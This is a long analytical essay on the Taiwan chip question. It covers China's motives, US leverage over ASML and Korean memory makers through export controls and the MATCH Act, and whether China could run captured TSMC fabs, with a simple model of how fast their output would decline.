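David Sacks, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor who advised President Trump on AI), thinks both sides pay too much attention to chips. In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, written against proposals to deter China by planning to destroy the factories, he argued that Beijing's wish to control Taiwan predates semiconductors and would be just as strong if Taiwan were a poor farming society. He also argued that if China uses force, it will already have accepted the economic costs, so neither the hope of getting TSMC nor the prospect of losing it is likely to determine whether it invades.

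History supports him on the motive. Mao's government prepared to invade Taiwan in 1950, and in 1954 and 1958 it shelled islands held by the government in Taipei, long before Taiwan made chips. Julien Oeuillet, in the Taipei Times, makes a similar argument about the United States, which he says has wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of Taiwan since 1945 and would want to even if the island had the economy of Guam. He overstates the continuity, because President Truman said in January 1950 that American forces would not get involved in the Chinese civil war, and he sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait only after the Korean War broke out that June.

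Sacks's argument is less convincing on timing. Beijing has wanted Taiwan since 1949, so that wish alone cannot explain why it would attack in one year rather than another. It has waited more than 75 years, presumably because the likely losses or risks were too great. If so, anything that changes them could change the date. The chips might account for only a small part of the losses, as Sacks believes, but they could still matter without being the motive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decisions and AI to be an extra incentive.

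The missile strike on TSMC alone that Thompson imagines would kill Taiwanese workers and wreck the island's most important industry without bringing Beijing any closer to its political aim of unification. Chinese officials have accused the United States of planning such destruction. In March 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why Washington talked of peace while secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Sacks thinks this message helps Beijing weaken Taiwanese trust in the United States, and China would lose that advantage if it destroyed the factories itself. China would have less reason to care about this loss once it had decided on a full invasion.

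### What is known about Beijing's view

In its official statements, China treats Taiwan as a question of territory and national unity. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to its secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. None of these conditions concerns chips or any other part of the economy. Hsiao points out that Xi has made unification part of his "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". When Xi met President Trump in May 2026, he called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and, according to Chinese state media, warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

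These texts are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but not of how it weighs the costs. A government that presents unification as a national duty would be unlikely to announce that it was waiting because it needed processors, and a law about when force is legitimate cannot show when the leadership would think it wise.

Chinese commentators have been more direct. Chen Wenling, the economist who spoke in June 2022 of seizing TSMC, worked at a research centre with close links to the government. Her speech therefore shows that people near policymaking saw the factories as a possible prize, or were at least willing to say so. But she was not a military planner and was talking about what to do after sanctions, so her remark is weak evidence of whether the chips would lead China to start a war.

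Hsiao thinks the proposed ban on using foreign foundries is evidence against the idea that China wants Taiwan for its factories, because a government that expected to own them would not make its companies stop using them. That is reasonable, but other explanations also fit the proposal. Beijing may expect more American restrictions, or it may want to be ready for a war that cuts off Taiwanese supplies. The second motive would be much worse for Taiwan. Whatever the motive, if Chinese companies stop relying on TSMC, China has less to lose from attacking Taiwan.

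China's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. Its largest military exercises around Taiwan have followed political events, such as Pelosi's visit in August 2022, President Tsai's meeting with the next speaker of the US House in April 2023 and President Lai's inauguration in May 2024. It responded to the American chip controls of October 2022 with a complaint to the World Trade Organization, and later restricted exports of metals that chipmakers need. In 2025 it put unprecedented controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. So far China has responded to technology restrictions with trade measures and has used military threats over Taiwan's political status, which fits Sacks's view better than Thompson's.

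However, the pattern comes from years when p was probably small, and Thompson's argument is about what China would do if p became large. Trade measures were also an easy way to respond while China still expected to catch up. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that it was unclear whether Xi believed AGI was close, and they listed reasons for him to wait, including a weak economy, corruption in the army and its lack of combat experience. They noted that Chinese companies seemed more interested in using AI in areas such as robotics than in racing to AGI. Xi has ordered the army to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, but the order doesn't show that he has decided to attack or what part chips would play in such a decision.

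Surveys of foreign specialists cannot fill this gap, because the specialists infer Beijing's intentions from the same speeches, exercises and trade measures. Their agreement would show how outsiders read that evidence but add little to it. The discussions that would settle the question take place among a few party leaders, who have strong reasons to keep them secret.

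## How far Washington controls Dutch and Korean suppliers

Thompson, Copeland and the supporters of chip controls all assume that the American government can decide whether China gets TSMC's chips or ASML's machines. Foreign companies make both, mostly in foreign factories and under other governments' laws. One view is that an ally's plant serves the United States as well as an American plant would, because it needs American parts and American export rules bind its owner. The other view is that the host state can refuse, delay or ask for something in return. Sastry and colleagues count it as an advantage of AI chips that sellers can withhold hardware much more easily than data or algorithms, but the sellers of EUV machines and most HBM are foreign companies.

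### How an American rule binds a foreign factory

The US Commerce Department licenses exports of goods with military uses, and it has two main tests for whether its rules cover goods made abroad. Under the older test, a foreign company usually needs an American licence to sell a controlled machine to China if American parts make up more than 25% of the machine's value.

The foreign direct product rule looks at how a company made the goods. It works in steps:

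1. The department asks whether the product, or the essential machinery in the plant that made it, came directly from American software or technology.
2. It checks its lists. The rule may cover the product (an AI processor above a certain performance, for instance) or the buyer.
3. If both conditions hold, the seller needs an American licence, even if the goods never come near the United States.
4. A company that sells without one risks a fine, and the department can cut it off from American tools and software.

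Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so almost all advanced chips meet the first condition.

The US Commerce Department rewrote its foreign direct product rule in May 2020 to cover chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and shipped its last chips to the company in September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Samsung and SK hynix stopped selling Huawei memory at the same time. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea had banned these sales. This is the best evidence for the view that a plant in an allied country is as useful to Washington as one in the United States.

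The rule only works if the seller knows who the buyer is. In 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese company, Sophgo. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such chips. The department has tightened the rules several times since then. In November 2026 it cut back a fast track that chipmakers could use for orders from designers in third countries if an approved packaging firm was involved, as 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies abroad, but Korean firms feared that Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies would also lose business.

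The United States has more direct control over ASML through the parts it buys from California. In an EUV machine, a laser from TRUMPF hits tiny drops of tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the unit that turns the laser and the tin into a working light source. The American government can require export licenses for these parts and forbid their use in machines for China. It could also stop all shipments, but then ASML could not supply TSMC or Intel either, and American companies would run short of chips. A threat to withhold the parts is therefore believable only if it is limited to Chinese orders.

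American law also applies to the suppliers' American staff. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred US citizens and residents from helping China make advanced chips without a licence, and within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there.

Washington also has two sources of influence that do not depend on American export law. The United States protects both the Netherlands and South Korea, so their governments have reason to listen. And the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports itself, so at Washington's request it can block sales that American law does not cover.

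### The Dutch licence

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. According to a Reuters investigation from January 2020, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but the Commerce Department found that the machine's American content was below the 25% that would have let them do so. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and White House staff showed Rutte an intelligence report when he visited in July 2019. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, which had expired a few weeks before the visit. It did not formally refuse, but ASML never shipped the machine.

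The United States got what it wanted on the most important machine in the chip supply chain, but it had to ask the Netherlands. Nobody has published evidence that it threatened the country, and the Dutch government had its own security concerns about China.

The next dispute was over ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which print finer lines by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese foundries use them to make their most advanced chips. After the American controls of October 2022, American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese rivals could replace them in China. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and from that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its better immersion machines.

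In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed control over ASML's sales of two less advanced immersion models to certain Chinese factories. It did this by lowering the limit on American content, above which its rules apply, from 25% to zero for these sales. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch regained control of the licences, but had to adopt most of the American policy to do so. In December 2024 the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a wider set of rules on chipmaking tools because both had controls of their own.

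That arrangement came under pressure in April 2026, when a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, argued that American rules were stricter than the allies' and that allied companies were filling the gap. The Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in its *STATEMENT* that the Netherlands and Japan had no matching restrictions. That is true of servicing and many machines, but the coalition left out the Dutch licences in force since 2023.

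The bill would work to a timetable.

| Days after the bill becomes law | What the American government must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start urging allied governments to match American controls |
| 60 | List the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls cover |
| 90 | Tell Congress which allies have not moved, and what incentives might persuade them |
| 150 | Restrict American-made tools, and certify for each ally either that it has matched the controls or that diplomacy has failed |
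| 240 at the latest | Make that certification, if the government has used its one waiver of up to 90 days |

If diplomacy fails, the Commerce Department must control the ally's machines directly, restrict the use of essential parts in them, or do both. The bill covers foreign products with any American content, as well as products that contain chips presumably made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips. Manufacturing Dive describes this as an expansion of the foreign direct product rule, but the bill goes beyond that rule. The 25% American-content threshold that stopped American officials in 2019 would no longer protect any supplier.

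The bill covers all immersion machines and would bar the supply of any covered item to the main Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei. It would also end servicing, defined to include repairs, remote software updates and troubleshooting. Unlike a processor, a lithography machine needs spare parts and engineers to keep running. A servicing ban would therefore gradually stop equipment that Chinese companies already own, much as a ban on fuel would stop a reactor.

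Dutch ministers have opposed the bill since the spring. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) covered their second trip to Washington in June. The foreign ministry objects mainly to rules that reach beyond American borders, which it called "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands would always make its own decisions on export controls (The News International, 2026, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The April text is a little milder and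 would still let ASML supply plants in China that foreign companies already own, and sell simpler machines to Chinese companies not on the list.

Congress was close to acting in early December. Lawmakers had moved in July to add the bill and two others on China to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and the idea gained support in November after spying allegations connected with Nvidia. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the restrictions could weaken the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider 2026, *Dutch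 parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, then announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). By 5 December Congress had not yet voted, and the final text could differ from the April version.

### Could the Dutch refuse?

European governments once defeated a similar American rule. In June 1982 President Reagan banned foreign companies from using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies on their soil to deliver anyway. In September a court in The Hague ruled that the United States had no jurisdiction over Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, and ordered Sensor to honour its contract. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

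The European companies hurt by the 1982 ban could fill the orders largely without further American help. ASML could not do the same, because if it defied the American government, it could lose the light sources it needs for customers everywhere. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, but the company expects only about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The rest of the business is about four times as large and is growing quickly because of AI.

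A European court or government could still order ASML to ignore the American rule. Since 1996, an EU law has forbidden companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. The EU updated this law when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large companies such as Total and Siemens still left Iran because the American market was worth more to them. ASML would probably also follow the American rule if Congress passed the bill.

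The Dutch government is better placed to bargain before the bill takes effect than to resist afterwards. It could offer to end some servicing, or to require Dutch licences for more models, in return for keeping the rest of the trade. The bill encourages such a deal by letting the Commerce Department lift its controls from an ally that adopts equivalent ones. It also states that an agreement is the best and most lasting way to align the controls.

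ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions will only push Chinese toolmakers to develop their own machines faster. Senator Andy Kim, one of the bill's sponsors, says China must not gain the means to make advanced chips itself. Both could be right. If ASML left, Chinese toolmakers would have more customers and more government money, but Chinese foundries would have worse machines until those toolmakers caught up. How long that would take matters most, and outsiders disagree about it.

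### Nexperia

The Dutch government has also acted against a Chinese owner. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that car manufacturers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which no minister had used before. The law let him block company decisions. He said he feared that production capacity and knowledge would leave Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and gave an administrator control of almost all the shares.

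On 4 October, days after the order and before the Dutch had made it public, the Chinese government banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of the finished chips went through a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. After President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, China began to allow some exports again, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order.

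The Nexperia case is weaker evidence of Dutch independence than it first appears. The order came a day after the United States extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies, including Wingtech, to their majority-owned subsidiaries. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. The Dutch made the decision under their own law, but American rules had created a reason to want Wingtech out.

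The dispute has since reached a stalemate in the Chinese and Dutch courts. By the end of August 2026 a Chinese court had frozen up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that these included Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The Amsterdam court's appointees have been looking for new investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the appointees proposed splitting off the Chinese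 business, which they deny.

The Netherlands could take control of the head office and the shares, but China kept the packaging plant. China could cut off the supply without an attack because the last step of production was already on its territory. ASML is less exposed because it builds its lithography machines outside China, but China could still hurt it by withholding the rare earths used in the machines' magnets and lasers.

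### South Korea's memory

The United States was much blunter with South Korea. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of HBM to China without a licence. The ban applied to Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule, because Samsung and SK hynix use American tools. It covered stacks that move more than a set amount of data per second for their size, and the department set that limit low enough to include every type then in production. Chinese companies needed HBM for their own AI processors and could not yet make enough of it.

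Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea got no exemption from the wider rules on chipmaking tools issued the same day. Its trade ministry said the effect on Korean companies would be limited and promised to talk to the Americans. Samsung had more to lose than SK hynix. Analysts' estimates of China's share of Samsung's HBM sales that year ranged from about 20% to 30%, while SK hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia and had little left for other buyers.

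South Korea's mild reaction may be weak evidence of its dependence on the United States. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law the day after the rule came out, and parliament impeached him eleven days later, so the government had other concerns. Korean HBM also still reaches China inside Nvidia's H200 processors, but only when the American government approves the sale.

The harder bargaining has been over the Korean companies' plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes ordinary working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, in a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. By most estimates, Xi'an and Wuxi each provide more than a third of their owner's output of that memory type. China is also a very large market, and Samsung's exports there came to about 65 trillion won in 2024, slightly more than its exports to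 the Americas.

These plants depend on American tools. The United States exempted them from its controls in 2022, and in 2023 it gave them open-ended permission to import equipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department called this a "Biden-era loophole" and replaced it with yearly licences that limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Although the plants belong to Korean companies and are in China, the United States can wear them down by refusing new tools and parts. It had already used this power over EUV machines, which SK hynix did not install in Wuxi after American officials objected in 2021.

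Samsung and SK hynix are raising their spending on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027 despite the yearly licences, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026). Samsung said it was modernising its plant in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). The US Commerce Department had announced in August 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades, so it seems that either the department is more flexible in private or the companies are getting tools elsewhere.

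SK hynix tried to trade investment in the United States for export licences. Its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York, and wanted licences to fill empty space in the Dalian plant, whose profits would help pay for the New York plants. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed eager for the investment, but Jeffrey Kessler, his under secretary for export controls, did not want more American tools going to China for expansion. Solidigm gave up its option on the land in early December, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that relies on Reuters for the facts.

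Neither side got what it wanted. The Chinese analysts Ma quotes blame American policy for cutting off the money that would have paid for American factories. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) also starts from the New York plan and argues that the United States needs Korean cooperation. But these were flash memory plants, so the outcome is poor evidence about HBM, where Korean companies earn most of their money from American customers and would lose far more in a quarrel.

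South Korea's HBM plants are close to North Korea. Samsung's lines at Hwaseong are about 80 km from North Korean territory, its newer site at Pyeongtaek and SK hynix's at Icheon about 100 km, and SK hynix's plant at Cheongju about 150 km. All four sites are beyond the reach of most North Korean artillery but well within range of its larger rockets and ballistic missiles. The United States stations about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and its promise to defend the country includes nuclear weapons. The South Korean government would therefore take a large risk if it quarrelled with the United States over exports.

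Even so, South Korea does not do everything that Washington asks. China banned the American company Micron from important infrastructure in 2023, and the White House reportedly asked the South Korean government to keep Samsung and SK hynix from taking over Micron's sales. A Korean official answered that this was for the companies to decide. Washington could only make a request because no American rule covered those sales.

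### Does American protection explain who gives way?

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American troops or an American treaty, gave up their reprocessing plants, while Pakistan and Brazil refused. American protection explains the decisions of these four buyers, but it explains those of the sellers less well. West Germany stopped new exports a year after France did and kept its contract with Brazil, even though it had about 200,000 American soldiers on its soil and no nuclear weapons, while France had its own bomb.

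Later cases are mixed too. Britain and West Germany resisted the pipeline ban in 1982, although they depended on American forces against the Soviet Union. Japan, which also depended on American forces, agreed in 1986 to limit cheap chip exports and buy more foreign chips. In *The Endless Chip War*, Kumar (2026) blames American trade and political pressure for the decline of the Japanese chip industry, though competition from South Korea also played a part.

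Today's three host countries behave roughly as the theory predicts. Taiwan depends most on the United States, and in 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. South Korea accepted the HBM ban with little protest. The Netherlands, which is far from China and has other European allies, is openly opposing an American bill. It once held out in a similar way against Britain and West Germany over the Urenco sale to Brazil.

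The money at stake explains the same order almost as well. SK hynix could sell all its HBM to Nvidia, so the ban cost it little. A ban on immersion machines and servicing would cost ASML several billion euros a year. Despite its dependence, South Korea also pushed back over its plants in China, where more money was at stake. The Dutch gave way on EUV in 2019, when the sale was a single machine and chipmaking with EUV had barely begun.

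American protection probably matters most when American law does not cover the goods and the United States has to ask other governments to restrict them, as it did with EUV machines. When the law does cover them, companies usually comply because they need American tools and customers, whatever their governments think. TSMC, for example, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 without any order from Taipei. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Dutch government will be able to bargain over less of ASML's trade.

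These levers can stop sales, but none of them can make a foreign company produce. The American government could keep HBM from China but could not get SK hynix to build in New York on its terms. In a shortage, American law lets the president give priority to military and other essential orders at plants in the United States. Only the Dutch and South Korean governments have such powers over plants in Nijmegen and Icheon, and the Dutch order against Nexperia showed that a host government may use them. In 1965 the American government could both stop sales from its enrichment plants and make them produce.

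## Whether China could run captured chip factories

American and allied control over chip suppliers would matter most if China took TSMC's factories. Germany could run the Vemork heavy water plant after capturing it because the plant needed little besides local water, electricity and Norwegian workers. A leading-edge fab also needs materials, spare parts and engineers from Japan, the United States and Europe. Officials in Taiwan and analysts in Washington have argued that China would therefore be unable to use the factories if it captured them.

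### What a leading-edge fab uses up

TSMC's largest plants, which it calls gigafabs, can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, or about 23,000 a week. If each wafer needs around 80 printed layers, a plant that size has to coat, expose and develop wafers about 1.8 million times a week. Each pass uses photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. The photoresist for the most advanced chips comes mostly from Japanese companies. Etching and cleaning use up special gases and acids. These materials must be very pure. In early 2019 a faulty batch of photoresist spoiled so many wafers that TSMC cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million.

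The machines also need constant maintenance. TrendForce notes that installed tools still need calibration, software updates, repairs and replacement of worn parts. In an EUV machine, for example, the tin that gives off the light also dirties the mirror that collects it, so engineers regularly have to clean or replace the mirror. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' fabs to maintain their tools, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. These two companies, one Dutch and one Japanese, are among five that have 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking tools, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 statement to the US Congress. The other three, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American and sell mainly deposition, etching and inspection tools.

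The table ranks the inputs by how soon a leading-edge line would stop without them, assuming an undamaged factory with power and water. The times are rough estimates, because neither TSMC nor its suppliers publish their stocks.

| Input | Main suppliers | How soon its absence would stop the line |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | TSMC's own staff, with toolmakers' engineers on site | Days |
| Special gases and chemicals | Japanese, American and European companies, some with plants in Taiwan | Weeks |
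| Parts and service for EUV machines | ASML, with components from Germany and the United States | Some machines within weeks, most of the line within months |
| Photoresist | Japanese companies | A few months, since it spoils in storage |
| Blank wafers | Mostly Japanese companies, some Taiwanese | Months |
| Parts and service for deposition, etching and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Many months, perhaps years |
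| New chip designs | Nvidia, Apple and other customers | A year or more |

Designs come last because the patterned plates for chips already in production are at TSMC's own sites. A captor could keep printing Nvidia's processors without Nvidia's permission. Some Chinese companies also have designs ready for TSMC's processes. In 2025, for example, the phone maker Xiaomi launched a 3-nanometre processor made by TSMC.

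American tools matter less to running the captured factories than many people in Washington assume. In a Council on Foreign Relations article against destroying TSMC, David Sacks argued that the United States could bar its companies from supporting the factories, leaving them unable to maintain their equipment. China's own fabs provide a partial test of this argument. In October 2022 the United States stopped its toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but SMIC South, the most advanced of them, has kept running and expanded. McGuire attributes this to the Dutch and Japanese companies that still service it, and thinks China probably could not keep its deep ultraviolet machines going without ASML.

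SMIC is easier to keep running without American support than TSMC would be, because it makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV and has had years to find substitutes and build up stocks. Even so, its experience suggests that an American withdrawal alone would not stop a captured fab quickly. The Netherlands and Japan would have to withdraw as well.

### How fast output would fall

A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that a line can make only as much as its scarcest type of tool allows, that the scarcest type is the EUV machine, and that a fixed share r of the remaining machines fails each month because nobody has the parts. Then

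output after n months = (1 − r)ⁿ

as a share of normal output. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows r, so the table tries several values.

| EUV machines lost each month | Output after 6 months | Output after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |
| 10%, but only after three months' stock of parts runs out | 73% | 39% |

Technicians could also strip broken machines for parts. If that halved the failures, a loss of 10% a month would become 5%, and the line would still make 54% of its normal output after a year.

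The only published estimate of how fast fabs would fail without foreign servicing is for fabs in China. ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts think all the tools there would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them, which corresponds to a loss of 20% a month or more. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would halt, because the engineers who service the tools are mostly Chinese and would stay, and because other companies sell copied parts. It makes an exception for lithography machines, which China might be unable to replace for some years.

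The model also shows why strength in other tools would not help much. If 3% of the etching machines failed each month, 69% would be left after a year. But with only 28% of the EUV machines left, output would fall to 28%, and new Chinese etching machines would not raise it.

A declining line could still be worth having for a government that wanted chips for its army and AI companies, even if the decline would ruin TSMC as a business. If output fell 10% a month, the factory would make about six and a half months' normal output in its first year. By the end of that year, output would be down to 28% of capacity, which for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips would still be about 47,000 wafers a month. China's own factories have no EUV machines.

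That calculation holds only if the other supplies and the staff arrive. If one essential chemical ran out, or most of the engineers stayed at home, output would be close to zero whatever the condition of the machines. Without servicing, the machines would also produce a smaller share of working chips, an effect the model does not include.

### What TSMC, Taiwan and ASML have said

The best-known answer is Mark Liu's. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he told CNN in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics. He explained that the factories need a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software to diagnose faults. He did not base the claim on TSMC's staff refusing to work for an invader, or mention any way to switch the machines off.

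Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, also said the factories could not work without foreign equipment and very pure raw materials, so there was no need to destroy them in an invasion, Tom's Hardware reported. The bureau was responding to a proposal in a US Army journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy them.

Both had an interest in making the factories look useless to an invader, and Liu also had customers to reassure. But the historian Chris Miller, who has no such interest, told Fortune (2023) that every chip factory in Taiwan needs regular deliveries of parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. Fortune also checked the financial statements of five important suppliers. Only ASML's mentioned "scenario planning" for geopolitical risk, and the company would not elaborate.

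The claim that someone could switch the machines off comes from Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In the full article, which TechCentral republished, two of them said American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion to assess the risk.

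Nobody has confirmed this on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American departments that Bloomberg asked did not reply. Later writers have sometimes overstated the story. Pham and Scholten write that ASML and TSMC reportedly developed a "kill switch system", but Bloomberg's sources said that ASML can force a shutdown through its regular updates and servicing of the EUV machines. TSMC also has access to the machines' systems because it does some of its own maintenance under a joint contract.

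A remote shutdown needs a working connection, and China would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables early in a war. ASML or TSMC would therefore have to shut the machines down before an invasion was certain, or the machines would have to stop by themselves when they lost contact. No public evidence shows that they do this. Bloomberg's sources mentioned only EUV machines, so the older machines that print most layers might keep running. Engineers who knew the software well might eventually get around a lock.

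Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so using the switch would stop them weeks or months sooner than a lack of parts would. Unlike blowing up the factories, it would also leave the machines intact, and ASML could turn them back on if China withdrew or governments reached an agreement.

### What a captor would keep

A stopped factory would still contain much that China wants. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by May 2024, and TSMC had bought more of them than any other company. Chinese engineers have no complete, modern, working EUV machine to study. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a secret project in Shenzhen salvages parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them. The project lags behind ASML largely because it cannot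 get mirrors as precise as those from Zeiss, which captured machines would already contain.

Capturing a Zeiss mirror would not by itself enable China to make more, because measuring a mirror's shape is easier than polishing another to the same accuracy. Zeiss says each mirror takes months to produce. China could fit captured mirrors into its own machines or use them to keep other captured machines running, but it would have a limited number. The capture would probably help most by giving Chinese engineers a working standard for testing their own parts.

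The engineers might be more valuable to China than the machines. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. SMIC's progress to 7-nanometre chips owed much to Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. TSMC's process records would help such people even if the machines stood idle. The Soviet Union also benefited from the specialists it took from Oranienburg.

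Older production lines would be easier to keep running. Thompson notes in Stratechery that TSMC's Fab 2, built in 1990, is still in operation. Such lines use simpler tools, and many of their parts are available second-hand. McGuire thinks a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, a generation from 2004, so Chinese companies could help maintain lines of about that age. China made 34% of the world's older chips (28 nanometres and above) in 2023, and McGuire cites a projection of 47% for 2027. Adding Taiwan's lines would give it a clear majority, and carmakers everywhere would have to buy from it.

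China would also get the unfinished wafers. If a wafer spends four months in a plant that starts 100,000 a month, about 400,000 are inside at any time. With enough engineers, China could finish the wafers nearest to completion first, while the machines were in their best condition. Any AI processors on those wafers would still need high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and working packaging lines.

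### Chinese lithography in 2025 and 2026

The more lithography China can do itself, the better it could maintain captured machines. Its engineers completed the Shenzhen extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototype in early 2025. By December the machine was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to Reuters. It is many times larger than ASML's machine because attempts to match that size failed. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

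Even if China made a first EUV chip in 2030, volume production would take much longer. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips came 18 years later, in 2019. China may go faster because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it. Experts interviewed for The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) thought mass production before 2030 was highly unlikely.

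In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate prototype of an EUV light source and said that 90% of its components came from China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. Its main weakness is its low power of 15 watts. ASML's machines entered volume production at about 250 watts and could then print around 125 wafers an hour. With everything else equal, a 15-watt machine would print seven or eight.

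*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports doubts that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their controls are pointless. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, thinks state-funded projects also need to show results. Both explanations are plausible, but the Shenzhen project was secret until Reuters found it, so publicity cannot have been its purpose.

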